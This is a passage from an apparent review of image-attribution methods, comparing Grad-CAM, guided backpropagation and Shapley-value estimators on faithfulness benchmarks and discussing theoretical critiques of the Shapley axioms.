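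*Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses positions as players, as Cai does, but estimates their Shapley values by sampling instead of with a Taylor expansion. These values form the heat map. This method doesn't average gradients and isn't restricted to small changes, but it takes a lot of computation. The paper used 10,000 samples per image. If each sample is a complete ordering of the positions, a 14 by 14 grid requires nearly two million runs of the later layers.

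On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the average drop for VGG16 was 28.0% with Shap-CAM, 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. VGG16 has several fully connected layers, so Grad-CAM's approximation can fail. Shap-CAM and Grad-CAM were much closer in localisation, with 40.45% and 39.95% of the map's total score inside the object's box.

Zheng and colleagues also define absence differently, by replacing a position's activations with the feature map's average. If the average is taken separately for each channel, then in a network with global average pooling, replacing every position leaves the pooled values unchanged. The output therefore stays the same, and the Shapley values must add up to zero. The map then shows which positions contributed more than average, but it can't divide the score among them.

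### Does completeness make a map faithful?

To deal with saturation, Integrated Grad-CAM applies the path averaging of Integrated Gradients to Grad-CAM's channel weights. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Expected Grad-CAM* that this method underrates features that resemble the baseline. Their method draws baselines at random from a reference dataset and smooths the result.

*Not All CAMs Are Complete* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this approach. It proves that completeness is necessary and sufficient for the weights to minimise infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict for a disturbance and the change that occurs. Variants based on SmoothGrad violate completeness, so they can't be optimal by this measure.

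The minimum can be above zero. In the AND game, removing $x_1$, $x_2$ or both lowers the output by 1. To predict all three changes, the two scores would each have to be 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible.

A complete calculation can also produce an unfaithful map. The 2024 version of Expected Grad-CAM still reduces the improved gradients to one weight per feature map. In the earlier example, any single weight makes the two equally active corners equally bright, although only one of them affected the logit.

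*Soft Local Completeness* (2025) goes further and argues that completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Some methods achieve it only by rescaling the finished map to the right total, which adds no information about the model. This objection applies to completeness because it constrains only the total. Low infidelity requires predicting the effects of many different disturbances, which is much harder to achieve by rescaling.

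### GRALIS

*GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) derives a common mathematical form for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of Grad-CAM without the final ReLU. It describes this version of Grad-CAM as a first-order Taylor expansion around zero activations. Cai expands around the activations of the actual image, where Grad-CAM computes its gradients. The two expansions agree if the later layers are linear, but not in general. In the AND game, the gradient at zero gives scores of 0 and 0, while the gradient at the image gives 1 and 1. In the OR game, the scores are reversed.

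GRALIS is also a new attribution method that combines Shapley weights with integrated gradients. To measure one feature's effect, it moves that feature and the ones already revealed away from the baseline together. As a result, its scores for an interaction among $d$ features add up to only $1/d$ of the interaction's true value, if all sets of features get their ordinary Shapley weights. In the AND game, each feature gets one quarter, so the scores add up to one half instead of 1. Fanale derives the exact shortfall, so users can account for it.

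Fanale excludes standard Grad-CAM from the common form because of its ReLU. In a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM still satisfies two of the four Shapley axioms if the game is on activations and the output is a logit. A position that contributes nothing scores zero, and two positions with equal contributions get equal scores. Fanale's statement that it satisfies none of the axioms is therefore too strong for these networks. The ReLU does break the other two axioms. The scores don't add up to the change in output when some contributions are negative, and subtracting one class's map from another's doesn't give the map for the difference between their logits.

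## Which maps do better in tests of faithfulness?

When experimenters hide parts of an image in order of importance, Shapley values usually do better than Grad-CAM, as long as the estimates are accurate and the parts are a sensible size. Guided backpropagation does better than Grad-CAM on some images and measures and worse on others. But these tests come close to measuring the quantity that Shapley values average, which favors Shapley methods.

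### Removing and restoring parts of the image

The deletion test removes pixels or patches from highest score to lowest and records the network's probability for the class at each step. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores them in the same order. The result of each test is the area under the probability curve, which is roughly the average probability over all steps. A good map should have a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

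The two tests can call for different rankings. Suppose a network's score is 6 if patch A or patch B is visible, and patch C adds 2. Since A and B are interchangeable, there are three orders to compare:

| Order | Scores while restoring | Average (higher is better) | Scores while removing | Average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6, 6, 8 | 6.7 | 8, 2, 0 | 3.3 |
| A, C, B | 6, 8, 8 | 7.3 | 8, 6, 0 | 4.7 |
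| C, A, B | 2, 8, 8 | 6.0 | 6, 6, 0 | 4.0 |

The order A, C, B is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion. A map does well at insertion if its top patches hold different kinds of evidence, and does well at deletion if they include every copy of the same evidence. The Shapley values of 3, 3 and 2 give the order A, B, C, which is the best for deletion but not for insertion.

Both tests give the network images unlike its training photographs. Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) describes how it works. Experimenters replace the highest-scoring pixels of each image with the average colour, train a new network on the altered images, and compare its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with randomly chosen pixels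 replaced. If the map is good, replacing its highest-scoring pixels should lower accuracy more. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

That result counts against using the maps to find the pixels that carry information about the label. It is weaker evidence about whether the maps are faithful, because the new network can learn from pixels that the old one ignored. If the old network recognised a bird by its beak alone, a faithful map would mark only the beak. With the beak removed, a new network could learn to use the wings and be just as accurate.

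The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, as when the hole is shaped like a bird. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), which introduced ViT-Shapley, used four versions of its removal test. One retrained the network without giving it each patch's position, so the shape of the hole was of little use for predicting the class.

### Grad-CAM against Shapley estimators

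Jethani and colleagues published an early comparison when they introduced FastSHAP. They used ResNet-50 networks and two image collections, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Imagenette (ten of the ImageNet classes). They divided each image into 14 by 14 patches and added up the gradient methods' scores within each patch. They showed the masked images to a separate evaluation network, trained to imitate the original network's output when patches were missing, and measured how often its top answer matched the original answer.

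| | CIFAR-10 deletion | CIFAR-10 insertion | Imagenette deletion | Imagenette insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP-S | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

In this comparison, KernelSHAP replaces hidden patches with zeros, while KernelSHAP-S uses a second network trained on masked images. Grad-CAM did better than both of them and DeepSHAP on the deletion test, but the same or worse on the insertion test.

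Noise probably explains much of this. Jethani and colleagues describe the KernelSHAP maps as noisy and say they fail to locate important regions. If random errors scatter the top-ranked patches, removing them leaves neighbouring patches with similar evidence, so the network can still recognise the object. Restoring the same patches reveals scattered parts of the whole object, which may be enough to identify it. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so deleting their top-ranked patches removes a whole region at once, which works better in the deletion test.

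KernelSHAP's noise is unsurprising, given that each image had 196 patches. On three tabular datasets with only 12 to 96 columns, it needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the model to match FastSHAP's accuracy. FastSHAP trains its explainer on many images, which should average out some of the sampling error. It scored better than Grad-CAM in all four comparisons, although the difference of 0.01 for Imagenette deletion was within the margin of error.

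For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Grad-CAM took 0.38 minutes and KernelSHAP took 454 minutes. FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes, but it first needed 694 minutes of training.

*Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) also compared these methods on CIFAR-10 and found the opposite pattern for KernelSHAP. Grad-CAM did better than KernelSHAP at insertion (0.563 against 0.430) and worse at deletion ($-0.075$ against $-0.443$). FastSHAP again beat Grad-CAM in both tests, with 0.748 for insertion and $-0.133$ for deletion. The deletion areas are negative, so the curves can't be plain probabilities or accuracies, and the two studies therefore used different scales.

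KernelSHAP can also beat a learned estimator. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, KernelSHAP scored 0.990 on insertion and 0.589 on deletion, compared with 0.985 and 0.691 for ViT-Shapley. KernelSHAP's poor deletion scores in the FastSHAP study are therefore more likely to come from that study's settings than from Shapley values.

In the same paper, Grad-CAM was slower than ViT-Shapley when explaining every class. Grad-CAM needs a backward pass for each class, and these passes took 276 milliseconds per image on Imagenette and 986 on a collection of pet photographs with more classes. ViT-Shapley took about 10 milliseconds on both, because its network outputs the scores for all classes together.

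### The effect of the players

A larger comparison from 2026 shows how much depends on the choice of players. Prabhakaran and colleagues averaged the results of three networks (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16) on five image collections. They ran KernelSHAP in two versions. One used about 50 segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The other used Otsu thresholding, which separates light areas from dark ones and gives much coarser regions. Each cell below gives the deletion score, then the insertion score:

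| | Grad-CAM | KernelSHAP, 50 segments | KernelSHAP, light and dark regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.253 / 0.685 | 0.223 / 0.736 | 0.406 / 0.553 |
| Galaxy10 (galaxies) | 0.258 / 0.555 | 0.138 / 0.776 | 0.280 / 0.656 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.453 / 0.555 | 0.364 / 0.616 | 0.492 / 0.507 |
| Waterbirds | 0.420 / 0.852 | 0.337 / 0.890 | 0.591 / 0.684 |
| TissueMNIST (cells) | 0.174 / 0.460 | 0.157 / 0.445 | 0.377 / 0.407 |

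KernelSHAP beat Grad-CAM in nine of the ten comparisons when the images were divided into 50 segments, but lost nine of the ten when they were divided into light and dark regions. The networks, images and estimator were the same in both cases. When a white bird and a bright sky fall into one region, KernelSHAP has to give them the same score, however accurate its estimate is.

The scores behind these averages varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet. The averages also combine the networks, so they don't show whether Grad-CAM did worse mainly on the transformer, where researchers have not settled on one way of applying it.

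Methods that score individual pixels can do badly at insertion even when they do well at deletion. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients had the second-best deletion score, 0.144, but the worst insertion score, 0.435. Its highest-scoring pixels tend to be scattered. Removing them covers the object with fine specks, which can disrupt a network's filters, while restoring them produces a few dots that don't form a recognisable picture. GradientSHAP also uses gradients to score individual pixels, so it probably behaves the same way. This is one reason Grad-CAM can beat a method called SHAP at insertion without being closer to the Shapley values of image regions.

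Hierarchical Shapley methods can also do well in one test and poorly in another. On ImageNet, a version that divides the image into rectangles scored 0.847 for insertion, much better than Grad-CAM, but its deletion score of 0.280 was worse than Grad-CAM's. MorphoSHAP, the method that Prabhakaran and colleagues propose, had the best ImageNet scores in both tests, with 0.876 for insertion and 0.126 for deletion.

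### Two applied studies

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) tested Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP on three networks that detect malaria in images of blood cells. ResNet-18, MobileNetV3-Large and EfficientNet-B0 each had an accuracy of about 96%. For the removal tests, they chose 100 images that all three networks had classified correctly and divided each image into 196 patches. Restoring patches in the order given by any of the four methods raised the network's confidence faster than restoring them in random order.

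A saliency map should at least beat a random order, but Grad-CAM did worse than random at deletion in the crop-disease network of Mandal and colleagues. Kanamugire and Djoumessi also conclude that Grad-CAM and Score-CAM consistently locate the diagnostically relevant regions, whereas the two pixel-level methods are less focused, especially on ResNet-18. They base this conclusion mainly on how example maps look, so it is about plausibility more than faithfulness.

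Their maps also changed when the images became noisy. With mild noise, Grad-CAM's maps kept a rank correlation above 0.9 with the originals. As the noise increased, the maps of all four methods became less stable, sometimes while the predictions were still mostly correct.

Tempel, Groos and colleagues (2024), in *Choose Your Explanation*, compared SHAP and Grad-CAM on networks that classify human movement from the positions of body joints over time, rather than from images. One dataset covered 60 everyday actions, and the other had 557 videos of infants at risk of cerebral palsy. They ranked the joints by each method's scores. Because moving a joint at random would often create an impossible body, they instead altered the learned weights that control how much each joint counts, and measured the effect on performance.

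This avoids unrealistic inputs, but it tests only the ranking of whole joints. SHAP also divided the credit between position, velocity, acceleration and the bones that link the joints, and changing a joint's weight can't show whether that division was right. Tempel and colleagues conclude that the methods are complementary, since SHAP gives detail about the inputs and Grad-CAM is faster and shows where the evidence is. Of the everyday actions, they explained only three, all by one person, so the study offers limited evidence for choosing between the methods.

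### Guided backpropagation against Grad-CAM

The benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues covers both gradient methods but no SHAP estimator. Its images come from ImageNet and ten medical collections. The scores for ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs include:

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.165 | 0.630 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.056 | 0.368 |
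| SmoothGrad | 0.083 | 0.564 |
| Occlusion | 0.073 | 0.248 |
| Plain gradient | 0.086 | 0.187 |

Grad-CAM was the best of the eleven methods at insertion and the worst at deletion. In the study by Jethani and colleagues, it did comparatively well at deletion and poorly at insertion. That study combined all the scores into patches, whereas here the pixel-level methods could rank single pixels. The difference in results fits the explanation about scattered pixels, although the two studies also evaluated the masked images differently.

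Guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient in both tests. A map can score well without explaining the class. If a photograph contains only one object and the map marks its edges, removing those edges will lower the probability of the correct class. The deletion score doesn't contradict the finding that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for every class. To detect that failure, experimenters would need to explain two classes in the same image and check that removing the pixels marked by each map affects its own class more than the other.

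Results on medical images were mixed. Kowsar and colleagues report scores for ResNet-50 on ten collections, but on two the network assigned almost every image to a single class. Guided backpropagation beat Grad-CAM in both tests on three of the other eight collections, and each method won one test on the remaining five. For breast ultrasound, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score (0.411) and the worst insertion score (0.474) of the eleven methods, the reverse of its ranking on ImageNet.

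Vision transformers normally have no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation gives the same map as the plain gradient. On ImageNet, both methods scored 0.257 on insertion and 0.163 on deletion for the transformer. Their average ranks over the six measures still differed, at 8.67 for guided backpropagation and 8.33 for the plain gradient, because two of the measures add random noise to the image and gave slightly different results. Random noise alone can therefore produce a difference of a third of a rank.

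The ranks have other problems. Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 2.67 in the main paper and 4.50 in its supplement. Two of the measures should differ, because one is based on confidence and the other on correct classification, but they have the same values in every row. The average therefore effectively counts one result twice. The raw scores are a better guide than a claim that one method "ranks first".

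### A test with a known answer

Experimenters can know in advance which parts of an image matter by building a network that can't use some of the image, like the masked VGG for which Grad-CAM highlighted rows the network couldn't see. They can also set a task whose answer depends on only one part of the image. Arras and colleagues describe an earlier test of this kind with synthetic flowers, where the class depended on features such as the colour of the petals or stem. But each image contained only one flower, so a map had no other object to highlight by mistake.

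Arras and colleagues' own test, CLEVR-XAI, used computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface. The network had to answer questions about each scene, such as what colour a particular sphere was. It correctly answered 98.2% of the 39,761 questions that had a single target object. A faithful map for a correct answer should put most of its score on the target.

They measured this in two ways. "Mass" is the share of the map's total score that lies on the target. "Rank" is the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that lie on the target, where n is the number of pixels in the target.

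| | Mass on target | Rank on target | Mass on target, large targets only | Mass on all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

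Grad-CAM did worst, and more than two thirds of its score lay on the empty background. This is partly because its grid is coarse. For large targets, its rank score rose from 0.17 to 0.55, about the same as the plain gradient's.

The network's design also puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. The convolutional layers process only the image, and the question enters afterwards. The feature maps are therefore the same for every question, and only the gradients can show which object the question is about. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions, which discards most of the information about where that object is. It can still give more weight to a feature such as "red", but it can't favour one red object over another. The comparison did not include HiResCAM, which keeps the gradient at each position, so the test doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of the coarse grid.

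The figures may slightly overstate Grad-CAM's performance, because Arras and colleagues left out cases in which its map was blank. They also checked their assumption about the target by using only questions about colour, which can be answered only from the target. Grad-CAM's mass score was again 0.09, and guided backpropagation's rose to 0.64.

The success of guided backpropagation seems to conflict with the evidence that it ignores the class. On average, 0.58 of its score fell on the target and 0.72 on all objects combined, so about 80% of the score on objects was on the right one. Arras and colleagues say this contradicts the conclusions of the randomisation tests, ROAR, and Sixt and colleagues.

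These results are compatible, at least where class is concerned. Asking a different question changes the network's input and therefore which ReLUs are on after the convolutional layers, a pattern that guided backpropagation uses. Explaining a different class for the same image and question leaves every ReLU as it was and changes only the weights at the start of the backward pass. Arras and colleagues explained only the answer that the network gave, so their results show that guided backpropagation can track which object the network is using, but not that it can show why the network answered "red" rather than "blue".

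The test included no SHAP estimator. The closest method was Integrated Gradients, whose result depended heavily on the baseline. Its mass score was 0.71 with the average colour as the baseline and 0.27 with black. That difference is larger than the one between Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. Arras and colleagues chose the best version of every method using the known targets, which a user with an ordinary photograph can't do. Shapley methods also need a baseline, so they may be just as sensitive to it.

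### How much do the tests favour Shapley values?

The insertion test and the Shapley value use the same ingredients. Suppose the test restores $d$ patches one at a time, and restoring the $j$-th patch changes the output by $\Delta_j$. If $v(\emptyset)$ is the output for the blank image, the average output over the steps is

$$v(\emptyset) + \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{d-j+1}{d}\,\Delta_j$$

Early changes get more weight because they raise the rest of the curve. In the three-patch example, the order A, B, C has changes of 6, 0 and 2, which gives $6 + 0 + \frac{2}{3} \approx 6.7$. A Shapley value averages the same kind of change over every possible order. If KernelSHAP and the test hide patches in the same way, KernelSHAP has an advantage over Grad-CAM because it uses the model's outputs on the same kind of partly hidden images as the test, while Grad-CAM uses only the complete image.

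Results from Jethani and colleagues suggest that this matters. Their evaluation network was trained on randomly masked images, much like the second network that FastSHAP and KernelSHAP-S use. When they switched KernelSHAP from filling missing patches with zeros to using that second network, its CIFAR-10 deletion score improved from 0.64 to 0.54 and its insertion score from 0.78 to 0.86. Part of the gain may come from more sensible handling of missing patches and part from the closer match with the test, but the scores alone can't separate the two effects.

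A method can also optimise its test score directly. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe search methods that try many masked images and keep the regions that raise the output most. The basic version, greedy search, tests every remaining region at each step, so 64 regions require about 2,000 runs of the network. Gu and colleagues report that such methods lead the insertion and deletion rankings, ahead of Shapley-style methods. This is to be expected if the rankings measure success at the task the search performs.

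A high score is still useful to someone who wants to know what hiding a region will do. Gu and colleagues used their masks to correct wrong answers from two models that answer questions about images. A single mask corrected 94.44% of the cases for one model and 96.00% for the other. Choosing masks by their effect is fine here because the effect is the goal. It becomes a problem only when someone treats the same score as independent evidence that a heat map describes the network's ordinary calculation.

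Methods that hide parts of the image don't always score well either. In the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues, occlusion did worse than guided backpropagation in both tests on ResNet-50, perhaps because hiding one square at a time misses evidence that also appears elsewhere in the image.

Tests based on an object's location avoid this circularity but have their own bias. Cedro and Chlebus found models that classified images well even though their maps barely overlapped with the regions annotators had marked. The maps could be wrong, or the models could be using something else in the image. CLEVR-XAI largely avoids this ambiguity because its backgrounds are uninformative, which isn't true of chest X-rays or pet photographs.

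How good a score is also depends on the size of the marked region. In the datasets Cedro and Chlebus used, the animals cover 29.7% of the pet photographs on average, and the marked areas of collapsed lung cover 1.4% of the X-rays. A random map would get rank scores of roughly these values, so a score of 0.2 would be worse than chance for the pets but about 14 times the chance score for the X-rays. The average collapsed-lung mask has 709 pixels, while one cell of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map covers 1,024, so even a correctly placed cell extends beyond the mask.

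In the removal tests, FastSHAP beat Grad-CAM in all six comparisons across two studies, though once by a negligible margin, and KernelSHAP with about 50 segments beat Grad-CAM in nine of ten. This advantage disappeared or reversed when the Shapley estimates were noisy or the regions were very coarse. Guided backpropagation had mixed results against Grad-CAM, doing far better on CLEVR-XAI but worse at insertion on ImageNet. None of these studies compared it directly with a SHAP estimator.

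## Do the Shapley axioms guarantee a faithful explanation?

The Shapley axioms don't guarantee a faithful explanation. They determine how to divide a total once someone has chosen a value function, but not which value function represents the model or what a user can infer from the shares.

### The axioms apply to the game, not the model

Sundararajan and Najmi point out that every Shapley explanation involves two functions, the model $f$ and the value function $v$ built from it. The axioms constrain the scores in terms of $v$, though users read the scores as statements about $f$. The dummy axiom assigns a score of zero to any feature that never changes $v$, but a feature can change $v$ without affecting $f$.

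The earlier classifier detects boats and ignores water. Suppose half of all photographs contain a boat, and water appears in 80% of photographs with a boat and 20% of those without. The photograph to explain contains both a boat and water. Marginal removal fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones, unlike conditional removal.

| | Conditional removal | Marginal removal |
|---|---|---|
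| Expected output, nothing visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the boat visible | 1 | 1 |
| Only the water visible | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Both visible | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of the boat** | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| **Shapley value of the water** | 0.15 | 0 |

Both sets of scores satisfy all four axioms. In the conditional game, conditioning on the water raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.8, so the water isn't a dummy there, although the classifier never uses it.

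Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that marginal removal is right because dropping a feature is an intervention on the model's input, not an observation about the world. They think it is a mistake to try to bring the SHAP software closer to its conditional definition.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a catch-22. One problem with marginal removal is that a model's builder can exploit its unrealistic inputs. They describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but behave fairly on the unnatural inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanation hides the discrimination.

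Conditional removal has a different weakness, because the scores depend on which features the user lists. In the earlier version of this example, where water appears in exactly the photographs with boats, the boat and the water each got 1/4. If the user also lists the boat's reflection, which appears in the same photographs, the three features get 1/6 each. The boat loses a third of its score although neither the photograph nor the classifier has changed.

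*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a solution that measures how the average prediction changes when someone actively sets a feature. It gives zero to any feature that affects the prediction neither directly nor through other features. This requires a causal model of how the features influence one another, which would be hard to supply for the patches of a photograph.

Fixing a single baseline avoids the problem with ignored features, but many methods still satisfy the four axioms when features are continuous. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that further axioms are needed to single out one method. One set leads to Shapley values with a fixed baseline, and includes the requirement that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature can't lower its score. Another set leads to Integrated Gradients, and requires scores proportional to the feature values whenever the output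 depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, the output is 216. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. It is hard to think of a reason for a user to prefer one extra axiom to the other for a heat map.

### What the shares leave unanswered

Kumar and colleagues also argue that the scores don't match the questions people usually ask, which are about why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values with an average baseline explain why the output differs from the average output, which may not correspond to any real case. For example, the boat classifier's average output is 0.5, though it never outputs 0.5 for a photograph.

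A well-chosen baseline helps with this. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan with a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. Those features then get a score of zero, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. But each score is still an average over many partial changes, so it doesn't give the effect of any particular action.

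Kumar and colleagues illustrate the danger with the function $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0 and a person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the Shapley value of $x$ is 2. Seeing a large positive score and knowing that 1 is above average, this person might try to raise $x$ further. But the output is already at its maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it.

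Kumar and colleagues also use an example from the philosophy of explanation. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer the temperature as an explanation because it was necessary, whereas either mutation could have been absent if the other was present. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with dividing the credit. If the baseline has neither the temperature nor the mutations, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranking agrees with the preference, but the values don't show that the temperature was necessary.

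The objection is stronger for products. If $f = x_1x_2$ and the features are independent with mean zero, each feature always gets half the output. At $(10, 0.1)$, both get 0.5 despite their very different values. The equal split is defensible because neither feature alone changes the expected output, but it doesn't show which feature would be worth changing.

Kumar and colleagues accept that the scores have a clear meaning for a linear model with independent features, where each score is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Sarpong and Commey, who defend the method, also limit its scope. They treat attribution as a narrow task and warn that people who mistake it for a causal effect will misinterpret it. This answers the objection only for users who don't need a causal or contrastive explanation.

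### High scores for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compare Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Marques-Silva and Huang show that an irrelevant feature can get a higher Shapley value than a relevant one.

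The smallest example comes from Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*. The model has two features, and all four combinations are equally likely:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is $(1, 1)$. When $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant. The expected output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with $x_1$ known, 1.25 with $x_2$ known, and 1 with both known. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected output by 0.25, and revealing it second lowers it by 0.25, so its Shapley value is 0. Revealing $x_2$ first raises the expected output by 0.5, and revealing it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

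The features are independent, so the two kinds of removal agree and correlation plays no part here. With a fixed baseline of $(0, 0)$, the scores are 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so the irrelevant feature still comes first.

One reply is that the model does use $x_2$. When $x_1 = 0$, changing $x_2$ moves the output from −0.5 to 1.5. $x_2$ is irrelevant only in that it can't affect the output while $x_1$ stays at 1. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats the two approaches as equally valid: Shapley values average a feature's influence over a neighbourhood of inputs, while minimal sufficient sets identify what the model used for this input alone.

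That is a fair defence of the 0.25 but a weaker one of the 0. A user who sees a score of zero for $x_1$ will probably conclude that it had no influence, even though fixing it determines the output completely. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this mistake. It guarantees that a feature with no influence gets zero, but a feature can also get zero because its positive and negative effects cancel.

To find out how common the problem is, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, some irrelevant feature had a larger score, ignoring signs, than some relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in about 10% of the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input, and had the largest score in about 0.16%. These figures give every function equal weight, although most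 of the functions look nothing like a trained classifier.

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the argument from functions with a few discrete values to continuous models whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate.

### The corrected scores

The critics later placed the blame more precisely. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the fault lies in the value function, not in Shapley's formula. The proposed replacement is

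$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the truth table, $v_a$ is 1 for any set that contains $x_1$ and 0 for the others, so the new Shapley values are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The same axioms now give the answer the critics wanted, which supports Sundararajan and Najmi's point that the choice of $v$ largely determines the attributions.

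The corrected scores are hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier. Computing any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features would require solving that problem. Marques-Silva and colleagues get around this with a tool called nuSHAP, which checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the explained input on those features gets the same prediction. The result is exact for the sample but may be wrong for the model.

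*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) compares nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on a convolutional network for handwritten digits. It measures how well the two methods' rankings agree on the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1. With SHAP's original signed scores, average agreement ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across the tabular datasets and was 0.0 on the digits. The paper's conclusion that there is essentially no correlation is too strong for the datasets that scored 0.84 and 0.70.

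The result for digits is also hard to interpret. Each image has 784 pixels, and if one method selects five pixels on a pen stroke and the other selects their immediate neighbours, the agreement is zero even though the two heat maps would look alike. Because the methods use different value functions, disagreement alone doesn't show which is closer to what the network did.

The strict version of $v_a$ may be of little use for photographs. Tiny changes spread over many pixels can change a network's answer, so perhaps only sets containing nearly all the pixels guarantee the prediction. If only the full image guaranteed it, this would be an AND game in which each of the $d$ pixels scored $1/d$, and the map would be uniform. The corrected scores are also never negative, so they can't show evidence against a class.

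### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result that covers every complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The user wants to know how the model behaves when one feature changes slightly, for example whether the output would rise or fall. Consider any rule for answering this from the scores, and take its probability of being right for the hardest rising model and for the hardest falling model. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on complete and linear scores can achieve a total above 1. In the language of statistical tests,

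$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

A model with one feature, whose input is 1 and baseline is 0, shows why. Completeness forces the feature's score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever happens in between. The score is therefore 1 both for $f(x) = x$ and for a function that climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls steadily to 1 at $x = 1$, even though the first function is rising near the input and the second is falling. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because these can include functions that depend on only one feature.

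The theorem needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and the baseline puts some weight on nearby values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a range of piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks. Algorithmic recourse involves working out whether a person should raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome. Spurious feature detection involves checking whether the output responds to something it shouldn't, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured survival outcome. Under the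 theorem, values close to zero don't justify that conclusion.

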